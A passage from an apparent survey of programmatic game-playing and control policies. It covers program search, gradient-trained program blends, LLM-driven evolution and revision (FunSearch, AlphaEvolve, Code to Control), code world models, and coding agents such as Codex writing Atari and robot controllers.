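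In DoorKey, the robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a door, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal on the other side. All three vector methods stopped at the first reward. Good programs did exist among the vectors, but the methods couldn't find the right region from a random start. Carvalho and colleagues took a program that scored 0.94, turned it into a vector and translated it back, which gave a different program that scored −0.5. A search started from that vector found a program that scored 0.72.

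A more direct comparison of the two kinds of search used hill climbing from 10,000 random starts on both vectors and programs. For every task and target score, searching programs was at least as likely to reach the target as searching vectors, and often much more so. Only a small share of starts scored above 0.5 in DoorKey or Snake, so restarting many times was essential.

The first stage of LEAPS is meant to make neighbouring vectors produce programs that behave alike. Carvalho and colleagues found that mutating a program directly, which needs no training, preserves its behaviour about as well. Mutation was also about 14 times as fast as producing a neighbouring program from a vector. Similar behaviour alone doesn't help a search, since it doesn't guarantee that any neighbour scores better.

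Hill climbing still depends on knowledge that people put into the grammar, which gives each option a fixed probability. For example, half of all new actions are `move`, and half of all new tests check whether the way ahead is clear. LEAPS uses the same probabilities to generate its training programs, so the probabilities don't explain the difference between the methods.

### Strategy games

Carvalho and colleagues took their method of mutating programs from research on strategy games. Much of that research uses MicroRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build units and fight. In that work, a policy is typically a program that loops over the player's units and gives each one an order, such as harvest, build or attack.

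In a two-player game, a program's score depends on its opponent. The simplest approach is to search for a program that beats the latest opponent, make that program the new opponent and repeat. This can cycle through the same strategies, because an early attack may beat a player who invests in growth, growth may beat heavy defence, and heavy defence may beat the early attack. Testing each candidate against every earlier opponent avoids the problem but requires more matches each round. In 2023, Rubens Moraes and colleagues proposed choosing a smaller set of opponents that give the search the most useful guidance.

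A *sketch*, a program with some parts left blank, can also help the search. Leandro Medeiros and colleagues showed in 2022 how to learn sketches by imitating other players, including weak ones. A weak player may make poor choices about what to build and when, but its program can still have a useful structure, such as a loop that gives workers and soldiers different orders. The search can keep that structure and look for better choices.

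### Learning programs by gradient

Like evolution, local search usually has only whole-game scores to guide it. It also has to find good constants for every program structure it tries. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents a method for scheduling factory jobs that runs a separate search for constants on each new structure before evaluating it.

Gradient methods use the individual decisions, but they need a policy that changes smoothly. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, achieved this by training a blend of many programs at once. Their method, π-PRL, can use the same form of grammar as the Pong example, except that each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with zero:

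```
E ::= A | if B then A else E
B ::= w0 + w1 × s1 + ... + wn × sn > 0
```

Each time the grammar offers a choice between an action and another test, the blend gives each option a probability. If ζ stands for one possible program structure, the policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta)\, \pi_{\zeta}(a \mid s)$$

where P(ζ) is the structure's share of the blend. The tests are also gradual. If the weighted sum is 2, for example, the policy follows the "then" branch with a weight of 0.88 and the "else" branch with a weight of 0.12. Training can then adjust the structure and the constants together.

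The blend is not yet a readable program, so π-PRL finishes by keeping the most probable structure, making its tests strict and training it further. Hu and colleagues found that keeping only one structure can ruin the policy. If two structures each make up half of the blend, the policy may rely on both and may not work with either one alone.

Their method, DiPRL, makes the blend settle on one program during training. It adds a penalty based on *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over programs of different depths:

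$$H = -\sum_{d} p_d \log p_d$$

Here p_d is the probability that the program has depth d, and each depth in this grammar corresponds to one structure. Two equally likely structures have an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.056. Hu and colleagues proved that the share of the blend lost in the final conversion is never more than the entropy, so a low entropy limits this loss. The method adjusts the penalty automatically during training, because a large penalty early on would fix the structure before the method had tried the alternatives.

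The table shows average scores over three runs on a grid game and two simulated robot tasks. The DoorKey game in the table is different from the Karel task.

| Task | π-PRL, blend | π-PRL, converted | π-PRL, trained further | DiPRL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 | −780 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 | −657 |

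DiPRL avoided π-PRL's collapse in the two robot tasks. In Ant CrossMaze, π-PRL's blend still scored higher than DiPRL's program, so settling on one structure probably lowered the score. Neural policies trained with PPO matched or beat DiPRL in all five discrete-action tasks, including CartPole and DoorKey, but did far worse in the two robot tasks, which are known to be hard for PPO.

DiPRL's language has no loops, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that on tasks that need them, DiPRL may produce a readable program that plays poorly. Making a language with loops, like Karel's, trainable in the same way would be much harder, because a small change in a loop's condition can change everything the agent does afterwards.

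### One language for fourteen games

The racing and parking languages each suit one task. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed one language for 14 games with continuous movement, including chasing, hiding, dodgeball and football. Its main sensor measures the distance to the nearest object in a given direction. Its `maxDirection` function finds the direction in which a given formula has the highest value.

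In one game, a robot has to find its way to a goal around obstacles. The best program usually heads straight for the goal if the way looks clear. Otherwise it picks the direction that maximises

```
free distance × alignment with the goal
              × alignment with a line 45 degrees to the goal's right
```

The robot has no map or memory, but it gets around many obstacles and escapes from narrow dead ends. It can get stuck in wide ones, where escaping may require moving away from the goal for a while.

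Gumin and colleagues found programs by *enumeration*, which tries every program from the shortest upwards. This is practical only if the language contains few duplicates, so they wrote dozens of *antipatterns*, rules that exclude redundant expressions such as "not not A". Excluding a short expression also excludes every longer one that contains it. For example, a toy language with one input, x, and one two-argument function, f, has about 210 billion expressions with up to six levels of nesting. If a rule forbids a call to f as the second argument of f, only seven are left. The real rules have a smaller effect, and some also exclude programs that aren't exact duplicates but are unlikely to be useful.

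The study compared enumeration, a coding agent, and a combination of the two. The coding agent was a language model that could edit and run programs. In the combination, the agent wrote a program sketch with one blank, and enumeration tried every short expression in that blank. Each method had 20 minutes per game. A program's score was its worst result over 5 to 50 episodes, so the search could drop a program after one poor episode.

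| Method | Average score (enumeration = 1) | Average programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Enumeration alone | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Agent's sketches with enumeration | 1.23 | 171,000 |

Enumeration on a laptop beat the coding agent, which tested far fewer programs and tended to settle on one idea early. In one game, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear and then collects it. Enumeration found that the mouse should keep pressing until the map was full of cheese before collecting any, a strategy the agent missed when working alone. Combining the two methods worked best because the agent could propose larger structures than enumeration could reach in 20 minutes.

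Gumin and colleagues also trained neural policies with PPO for 100 million frames per game, which took an average of 140 minutes. The combined method scored higher than PPO in ten games, lower in three and the same in one. Scoring by the worst episode favours the programs, because the search selects for that measure while PPO learns from average reward. PPO still had the higher average normalised score because of very large wins in two games. In one, it scored 157 to the programs' 24 by circling a button and pressing it rapidly. The program search found the same trick, but programs in the language can't press the button as often.

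## Language models that write and revise policies

Random mutation changes a program without using information about what it does or why it lost. Suppose the three-line Pong policy loses because its paddle arrives late. The policy could aim ahead of the ball by replacing `ball_y` with something like `ball_y + 5 * ball_dy`, where `ball_dy` is the distance the ball moves down the screen in one step. A search by random mutation has to find the addition, the multiplication, the velocity reading and a suitable constant, and connect them correctly. A language model that receives the program and a record of the lost points can make the whole change in one edit.

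A language model's edits usually leave the code runnable, so the search can use ordinary Python without a specially designed grammar. But a call to a language model takes far more computation than a random mutation, so the search has to use fewer candidates. Evolving the CGP players of 2018 took 10,000 evaluations per run, and the hill climbing of Carvalho and colleagues could test up to a million programs. Two of the systems below revise a policy only about 20 times.

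In all of these systems, a fixed procedure fills in a prompt template, takes the code from the model's reply and runs it. The model can't run anything itself, unlike a coding agent, which can call tools, write tests and study replays.

### Evolving a population

The best-known procedure of this kind is FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. It keeps a database of programs and works as follows:

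1. People write a function that scores programs, and a simple program to start from.
2. The software picks two programs from the database, favouring those that score well and are short.
3. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, naming the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1. The prompt ends with the first line of version 2, and the model writes the rest.
4. The software runs and scores the new program. It discards programs that crash, take too long or give invalid output, and stores the others.
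5. The cycle repeats from step 2.

Step 3 combines mutation and crossover, because the model can alter one program in the prompt or take ideas from both. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two programs in the prompt worked better than one, but more than two added little.

The database consists of several *islands*, populations that evolve separately. From time to time, the software empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. Keeping the populations separate gives unusual programs some time to improve before they compete with the leaders, which a search with a single parent can't do.

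FunSearch usually evolves only one function inside a fixed program. In one problem, it searched for large *cap sets*, sets of points on a grid with no three in a line. The fixed program adds points one at a time, always choosing the permitted point with the highest priority, and a fast language model writes the function that calculates the priority. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Although the model's edits were informed, the search still needed about a million samples from it.

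Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which evolves whole files of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems. FunSearch evolves up to 20 lines of Python and shows the model little except earlier solutions. AlphaEvolve handles hundreds of lines in any language, gives the model much more information and needs only thousands of samples. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it can keep the population varied by using islands or MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method that retains the best program of each kind, for example of each length.

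A stronger language model needs fewer attempts but isn't always the better choice. On one mathematical problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, perhaps because different models suggest different approaches.

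### Landing a spacecraft

This loop can evolve a policy if the scoring function runs it in the game. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Code Evolution for Control* on Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The policy receives eight readings, such as height, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. The software kept a population of ten programs, and GPT-4o wrote the new ones. Each program's fitness was its average reward over ten episodes.

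Guo and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the model. The FunSearch prompt shows it earlier programs in order of score. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) uses five instructions, such as to combine two programs or to change only the constants. EvoEngineer adds episode statistics, descriptions of how the program failed and hints about the task. An episode counted as a success if it scored at least 200.

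| Method | Calls to the model | Average reward | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch prompt | about 45 | 9 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 | 6 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 67 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | about 200 | 144 | 70% |
| PPO, one million steps | none | 214 | 60% |

The extra information seems to have helped a lot with 45 calls, although the EvoEngineer runs varied widely (±56). Some of the gain may come from the hints, which contain human knowledge of the task. The comparison also puts the FunSearch prompt at a disadvantage, because its designers used it with about a million samples.

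The longer run used about as many simulation steps as PPO and succeeded more often, but this is weak evidence that it found a better policy. If the success rates come from ten episodes each, they differ by only one landing. The program also scored poorly when it failed. Since 70 per cent of its episodes scored at least 200, the other 30 per cent averaged at most about 12 points.

The program is 59 lines long and divides the descent into three stages. At heights above 0.6, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0. The limit drops to 0.5 at heights between 0.6 and 0.2, and to 0.2 below that. The side engines correct the tilt and any sideways drift.

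In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model writes better policies when it has information about how earlier ones behaved. They compared ordinary EoH with MLES, a version in which the model also sees images of how the parent programs played. Both versions started from the same policies and made 2,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini. In Car Racing, where a perfect score is 100, the programs averaged 96.4 on new tracks with the images and 79.3 without. PPO averaged 94.5 after the same number of training episodes. In Lunar Lander, the images raised the score on new episodes only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, and PPO scored 0.85.

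The choice of model mattered more when the search had no starting policy. Without one, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.67 in Lunar Lander, where a score above 1 means that the craft landed in every training episode. The newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.01.

### Revising one program

A simpler loop keeps no population. The model revises the latest program after seeing how it played, then revises the result, and so on. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, used this loop on three Atari games with object-level observations. For Pong, it worked like this:

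1. People wrote a program with two functions. One predicts the height at which the ball will reach the paddle, and the other chooses the action. At first, the prediction was simply the ball's current height, and the action was a random move up or down.
2. The program played 400 steps while the software recorded what each function received and returned.
3. The program then played a game of about 4,000 steps. The software turned the score into a short written comment, such as advice to improve the paddle's positioning, with different wording for low, medium and high scores.
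4. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the code, the record and the comment, and rewrote the functions.
5. The cycle repeated from step 2, for a total of 20 iterations.

The best program came at iteration 11 and won without losing a point. It calculates where the ball will go, including bounces off the walls. Suppose the ball is at x = 80 and y = 170, moving 4 pixels right and 4 down per step, and the paddle is at x = 140. The ball needs 15 steps to reach the paddle, which would take it to y = 170 + 60 = 230. But the bottom wall is at y = 190, so the program reflects the extra 40 pixels and predicts y = 150.

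Without the long game in step 3, the model received only the reward from the 400-step samples, and the best Pong score was 7 instead of 21. The samples had to be short to fit in the prompt, and they often showed only a fragment of a game. Space Invaders has so many objects that its samples lasted only 15 steps.

| Game | Python program | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 19 | 14.6 |
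| Breakout | 353 | 302 | 443 | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 1,383 | 939 | 1,669 |

The Breakout score is far above the 13.2 that the 2018 CGP programs scored, but those programs had to find the ball in the pixels. Kuang and colleagues also turned sticky actions off, so a program's final score is not an independent test if they used the same game to choose the program.

The model had a lot of human help. The starting code for Pong included notes on the positions of the walls and paddles. The notes for Breakout included the fact that a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball bounce among the most valuable ones at the top. But the model could also infer some details from the record. When Kuang and colleagues left out the position of Breakout's right wall, the model placed it at x = 152, where the ball had reversed direction.

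The notes for Pong wrongly call action 2 "down", and the final program repeats the mistake. In Pong, action 2 is RIGHT, which moves the paddle up. The program still plays correctly because the notes also gave the right action number for each situation.

### Code to Control

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, removed most of the game-specific instructions. Their system uses the same prompt for every Atari game. The prompt describes the format of the observations, which list each object's position, size and velocity, and gives general advice on writing a good controller. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is not given the game's rules or a demonstration.

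The model writes a complete Python policy, which plays one episode. The next prompt contains that policy, its score and a record of its play, and the model revises the policy. Each run allows 20 calls to the model, one per episode. The software separately saves the program with the highest score so far.

In one Pong run, an early policy moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. It scored −8, and the record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The model's next revision aimed at the ball's predicted height five steps later and reduced the tolerance to 4 pixels:

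```
before:  target = ball_y                  tolerance = 8
after:   target = ball_y + 5 * ball_dy    tolerance = 4
```

Suppose the paddle is at 104 and the ball is at 100, moving down 3 pixels per step. The old policy stays still, because the difference is only 4 pixels. It starts to move five steps later, when the ball has reached 115 and is 11 pixels below the paddle. The new policy calculates a target of 100 + 5 × 3 = 115 and moves down at once.

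The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next episode. Both changes were part of the same revision, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. The prompt had already advised the model to anticipate, because a policy that reacts to current positions acts too late, so the idea of aiming ahead was not entirely the model's own. The record of play seems to have helped the model apply that advice to the paddle. The resulting program wins at Pong without calculating bounces, so winning doesn't require an accurate model of the ball's path.

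Ahmed and colleagues ran the system three times on each of six games, took the best single-episode score from each run, and used the median of the three. On all six games, the system beat PPO trained for 100,000 steps and a language model that chose every action itself. Against PPO trained for 20 million steps, it scored higher in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, and lower in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. On most games, it used fewer than 60,000 steps. Its scores may include some luck because they come from the best episodes, as the scores recorded during evolution did for CGP.

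### Why the best program must be kept

Revisions often made the policy worse. Of the 360 Atari episodes, 72 per cent scored below the best program found so far in the same run, and 28 per cent scored more than a quarter below the previous episode. Every revision was valid Python, and no policy crashed or returned an invalid action, but the model sometimes replaced working logic with logic that didn't work.

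If a run's 20 scores came in random order, with no ties, the *k*th score would beat all the earlier ones with probability 1/*k*. On average, 3.6 of the 20 would set a new best, and the other 82 per cent would fall below the best so far. The real figure of 72 per cent is only somewhat lower, and ties may account for part of the difference. The typical run therefore looks more like a series of attempts of varying quality than a steady climb. The best program appeared at a median of episode 5, although one run was still improving at episode 19.

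A run that returned its last program would therefore usually return a worse one than it had already found. Saving the best program solves this, but the model still always revises the latest program, so after a bad revision the next one starts from worse code. The 1+λ algorithm avoids this by going back to the parent whenever its offspring score lower.

Always revising the best program also has a drawback, because a program that scores slightly lower may be easier to improve. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, describe a system that revises programs until they pass a set of tests. It favours programs that pass more tests, but becomes less likely to choose a program each time a revision of it fails. They found this more effective than always revising the most promising program.

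### Fitting the numbers separately

Language models are better at writing the structure of a program than at choosing exact numbers. In a game like Pong, using a tolerance of 4 pixels instead of 5 may make little difference, but a robot with slightly wrong constants may fall over.

*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) adds a second search to a FunSearch-style loop. Before storing a program written by the model, the software replaces every number in it with an adjustable parameter. It then makes 100 attempts to improve the parameters with small random changes, keeping those that help.

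With a small language model of seven billion parameters, this method raised the reward on all five tasks. It rose from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum and from 34 to 153 for a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. The method needs many more simulations for each program, but these can run on ordinary processors while the language model generates the next programs on graphics cards.

Ahmed and colleagues go further for robot-like bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. There the language model writes no complete policy at all. It writes a list of *features*, which are quantities that might be useful for control, and a numerical search decides how much each one matters. The policy is

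$$\pi(o,t) = \operatorname{clip}\big(W\,\hat{\phi}(o,t)\big)$$

where *o* is the observation and *t* is the number of steps since the start. The function φ calculates the features, and the hat means that the software rescales them to similar sizes. The matrix *W* contains one weight for each combination of a feature and a motor, and "clip" keeps the result within the motors' limits.

For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with six motors, the model wrote 14 features, so *W* has 84 weights. The features include the body's tilt, its forward speed, the difference between the front and back legs, and sin(0.3*t*), which rises and falls regularly and could set a rhythm for the steps. The numerical search randomly changes all the weights, runs episodes and moves the weights in the directions that scored better. After fitting, the largest weights were mainly on features of the body's current state,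 so the runner mostly reacts to that state instead of following a fixed rhythm.

The model, here Claude Opus 4.8, receives 40 recorded steps of random movement but no feedback on how well its features worked. The system prompts it for six separate sets of features, fits weights to each and keeps the best. Unlike the Atari version, this one therefore has no revision loop.

The HalfCheetah policy ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. Other scores are less impressive than they look, because several tasks also give a reward for every step the robot stays upright. The Humanoid policy, for example, earned 473 points but ended 0.44 metres behind its starting point.

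It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. Ahmed and colleagues note that the same kind of random search had already done well on MuJoCo walking tasks without a language model. Fitting weights directly to the sensor readings would show how much the written features add, but their results table doesn't include this comparison.

### Programs that model the game

A language model can write a *code world model* instead of a policy. This program predicts what each action will do, and a separate planner uses it to try out possible actions before each move. In Pong, a policy might move the paddle to where the ball will be, while a code world model would simulate the ball, the walls, both paddles and the score.

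In WorldCoder, the language model writes one Python function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward. The software checks both against everything the agent has experienced and sends any wrong predictions back to the model so it can correct the code. It also requires that the simulated game offer some way of earning a reward, even if the agent has never earned one. This gives the agent a goal to pursue, and if the model's guess about how to earn a reward is wrong, the attempt produces new evidence. Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder on puzzles played on small grids.

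Atari games are harder to fit into one program. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore had a language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one rule, such as "touching a skull kills the player". The system combines their predictions by multiplying probabilities:

$$p(\text{next observation}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next observation})^{\theta_i}$$

A program that makes no prediction about an object gives every outcome the same probability, so it leaves the other programs' predictions unchanged. The system fits the weights θ to recorded play and deletes programs with very low weights, so it can remove a wrong rule without rewriting the rest. For Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult game of ladders, traps and keys, the system produced more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder's program for the same game had fewer than 100 lines and wrongly allowed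 the player to fly.

Both research groups tested these methods on Pong, with somewhat different results:

| Agent | Score in Piriyakulkij and colleagues | Score in Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code to Control | not tested | 18 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −17 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17 | −19 |
| Language model choosing each action | −20 | −17 |

The planners did far worse than Code to Control by either set of scores. PoE-World also had a short human demonstration, which Code to Control did not need. Ahmed and colleagues tested only one planning method, WorldCoder, on the other five Atari games, and Code to Control outscored it on all five.

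One reason is that small prediction errors build up over many simulated steps. The MuJoCo results suggest that the planner can also be a cause. Ahmed and colleagues compared their policies with WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, another method for writing code world models, from *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024). They also included published scores for a planner that used the real simulator and so made no prediction errors.

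| Task | Code to Control | WorldCoder | GIF-MCTS | Planner with the real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | −69 | −87 | 893 |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 8 | 57 | 229 |
| Swimmer | 321 | −19 | −11 | 318 |
| Humanoid | 473 | 299 | 154 | 1,861 |
| Reacher | −9.2 | −8.9 | −7.0 | −6.8 |

Code to Control beat both code world models on nine of the ten tasks, and beat the planner with the real simulator on six. So even a perfect world model would not have been enough for that planner to win those six. But the comparison is uneven, because Code to Control fits its weights by playing many episodes, and Ahmed and colleagues did not try to match the amount of practice.

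Planning has a clearer advantage in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning anything. PoE-World's agent collected the first key, worth 100 points, though its planner succeeded in only 5 of 9 attempts. WorldCoder scored 0, as did PPO after 20 million steps. Ahmed and colleagues did not test Code to Control on this game, and they suggest that planning may be preferable where looking far ahead matters.

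Planning also works well for board games. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn written rules and records of play into Python, then used tree search to choose the moves. This method beat a language model that chose moves directly. The tree search can list the legal moves and look many turns ahead, provided the rules in the code are correct.

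Lehrach and colleagues tested the predictions of world models written as code on random play, but *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found that a program can pass such a test and still be inadequate for playing well. Random play may never reach the situations that decide a game. The same problem appears in the Pong results of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, where WorldCoder and PoE-World predicted frames from random play about equally well because a random player rarely hits the ball.

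## Coding agents that maintain a policy over many trials

A coding agent makes the decisions that prompt-based loops leave to a fixed procedure, such as when to play, what to record and which program to keep. It can run a short test to find out what an action does, watch a video of a lost game, or go back to an older version when an edit makes the program play worse.

### Heuristic learning

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) named this way of working *heuristic learning*. Jiayi Weng maintains EnvPool, a library for running game environments, and wanted to check that the games behaved correctly. Running a neural network for every check took too much compute, so Weng asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, to write rule-based players.

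The first request was simply to write a strategy that solves Breakout, and the result was mediocre. A low score by itself explains little, because the agent may have misunderstood the actions, the ball detector may be wrong, or the policy may be weak. Weng then asked Codex to maintain a whole cycle of work:

1. Try some actions and inspect the observations.
2. Write detectors that find the important objects.
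3. Write a policy and play full episodes.
4. Record the score, settings and number of steps of every trial, and make videos.
5. Find out why the policy failed, and edit it.
6. Simplify the code and run it again to check that the score hasn't dropped.

The cycle trains no neural network, and the language model's weights stay fixed. Over many trials, the agent builds up software consisting of the policy, its detectors and tests, the record of trials, and notes on ideas that failed.

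Programs made of many hand-written rules are an old idea, and Weng argues that they declined because they were hard to maintain. A new rule fixes one case and breaks another, someone adds an exception, and eventually everyone is afraid to delete anything. Weng argues that coding agents make this maintenance easy enough for such programs to be worth keeping.

### Breakout from 99 to 864

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Codex first found the colours of the ball, paddle and bricks in the picture. It then searched the console's memory for values that changed with the objects' positions, and worked out which actions move the paddle right and left. The first policy read the positions from memory, predicted where the ball would land and scored 99. A version without an offset for digging a tunnel through the bricks scored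 387.

Three more rounds of edits took the score to 864, the maximum:

| Score before | What went wrong | Edit | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 387 | The ball settled into a repeating path that hit no new bricks | After a long time without points, hit the ball off-centre | 507 |
| 507 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim three steps ahead instead of six | 839 |
| 839 | The off-centre aim pulled the paddle away from the ball late in the game | Return to the centre as the ball arrives, and correct for a delay in the paddle's movement | 864 |

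The policy that scored 387 almost never missed the ball, so improving its accuracy would not have helped. Codex found what was limiting the score by inspecting the video and the last few dozen steps. It then changed the policy so that, after 1,024 steps without a point, the policy shifts its aim by 12 pixels to one side, then 12 to the other, then 6 to each side, which knocks the ball onto a new path.

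The second edit applies when a fast ball has already dropped to the paddle's height. Suppose the ball is at x = 100 and moving right at 4 pixels per step. The old policy sent the paddle to 100 + 6 × 4 = 124, and the new one sends it to 112.

The third edit applies from 432 points, when the player has cleared the first of two walls. The policy gradually removes the shift over the ball's last eight steps before it reaches the paddle, so a 12-pixel shift is down to 3 pixels when the ball is two steps away. It also adds a 2-pixel correction for the delay between choosing an action and the paddle moving. Codex tried several other changes at this stage, many of which had no effect.

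The final version scored 864 in each of three test episodes. Codex then replaced the memory reader with detectors that find the objects by colour. This image-only version scored 310, then 428, and reached 864 after seven episodes and 14,504 steps. Weng warns against concluding that Codex learned Breakout from images in 14,504 steps, because it had already developed the controller using the console's memory. Those steps cover only the change of input, and the memory version had used 43,303 steps just to reach 387.

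The same method produced strong policies for simulated robots. For Ant, a four-legged body with eight joints, Codex wrote a rhythmic gait that scored about 2,290 and raised its score to 3,162 by tuning it. Codex then added short-term planning. At every step, the policy tries dozens of small changes to the gait in a copy of the simulator and applies the best one, which raised the average score to about 6,000. A similar policy for HalfCheetah averaged 11,837, compared with 3,959 for Code to Control, though Code to Control had no simulator to plan with.

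### Fifty-seven games without supervision

Weng had chosen Breakout, a single game with simple rules. To see how the method does in general, Weng ran Codex three times on each of 57 Atari games with each of two kinds of input (the screen or the console's memory), for a total of 342 searches. Every agent received the same instructions and worked without human help.

The instructions banned using neural networks or reading the game's source code. Each search had a budget of 20 million frames, including frames used for probing and debugging. The agents had to keep searching when the score stopped rising. After each new best score, they had to simplify the code and check that it still scored as well.

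| Agent | Median human-normalised score |
|---|---|
| Codex, better input for each game | 0.83 |
| Codex, best single run for each game | 1.18 |
| PPO (OpenAI Baselines) | 0.80 |
| PPO (CleanRL) | 0.98 |

The 0.83 is the fairer figure to compare with PPO, although choosing the better of two inputs still favours Codex. The 1.18 uses the highest score from six searches per game, so it benefits more from luck. On this evidence, the programs were about as good as a standard neural method and improved in fewer steps early on. After about a million steps, their median was 0.32 with the screen and 0.26 with memory, clearly above PPO at the same point. By about 10 million, PPO had passed them, with a median of roughly 0.9 against their 0.81 and 0.59. These comparisons count only steps in the game and leave out the computing the agent used to read logs and write code.

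The screen gave better results than memory, which had brought no advantage to the simple learners of Bellemare and colleagues either.

Both Codex and PPO scored far above the human reference in Breakout, Boxing, Krull, Double Dunk and Demon Attack. Codex was relatively strong in Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO was much stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. The evolved pixel programs of 2018 showed some of the same pattern, doing well in Centipede and very badly in Star Gunner.

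One of the 342 searches produced a program that scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, four times as many as PoE-World's planner. But the program is an open-loop policy that follows a fixed route of 86 *macro-actions*, each a short series of joystick moves, and makes almost no use of what is on the screen. It could work because the agents played with sticky actions turned off. Weng treats the result as showing a limit of the method. A robust player for this game would need moves it can combine in new ways and a way to recover from mistakes, which are hard to write as a list of if-then rules.

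The setting without sticky actions applied to all 57 games, so programs for other games may rely on exact timing as well.

### The same budget for both methods

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison outside games. It compares a coding agent with neural methods on 13 simulated fluid-control problems, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets. The agent and the neural methods had the same sensors, actions, rewards and number of simulation steps. The agent had to log every attempt, including the steps it spent on controllers it abandoned early, then simplify the surviving programs and test them under new conditions.

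The programs scored higher than the best neural policy on eight problems, matched it on two and scored lower on three. In a turbulent channel, the program cut drag by almost 40 per cent and the best neural policy by about 30 per cent. When Garnier and colleagues gave the agent measurements from the whole flow around the cylinder, its best program scored worse than with the ordinary sensors (−0.33 compared with −0.12). They suggest that extra inputs increase the number of programs to search without making good ones easier to find.

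### Competing with archived human programs

Atari games are old, and a language model's training data may include a great deal about them. Researchers have since moved to larger and less familiar games, including StarCraft II and Civilization in *Compiled Agency* (2026). The most detailed results come from *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents AAArena, a benchmark built from a student programming competition at Tsinghua University. The competition introduces a new game each year, and contestants write programs to play it. AAArena contains 12 of these games and 1,920 of the contestants' programs.

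An agent receives the rules, the leaderboard and the source code of the program ranked 40th. It can test its own program in up to 128 small matches against opponents of its choice, which return detailed replays, and up to 16 evaluations against the whole pool, which return a rank and an Elo rating. In Elo, the system used in chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about 76 per cent of the points in a match. The final result is the agent's best rating from the full evaluations.

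Yang and colleagues tested seven combinations of a language model and a coding tool. They ran each combination three times per game and reported the median. The table lists the games by the length of their rules in a formal language, measured in units of code structure.

| Game | Length of rules | Human programs | Best agent's rank | Combinations in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1,127 | 44 | 1 | 4 |
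| SnakeGo | 1,538 | 141 | 1 | 1 |
| Rollman | 1,539 | 64 | 1 | 7 |
| MoneCraft | 1,823 | 112 | 1 | 3 |
| AntWar | 2,160 | 114 | 5 | 0 |
| LostSpace | 2,297 | 111 | 1 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 2,531 | 170 | 1 | 6 |
| Generals | 2,683 | 197 | 10 | 0 |
| Dorado | 4,241 | 323 | 2 | 0 |
| Miracle | 4,391 | 253 | 6 | 0 |
| LOTA | 4,513 | 200 | 15 | 0 |
| AntWar2 | 6,368 | 191 | 5 | 0 |

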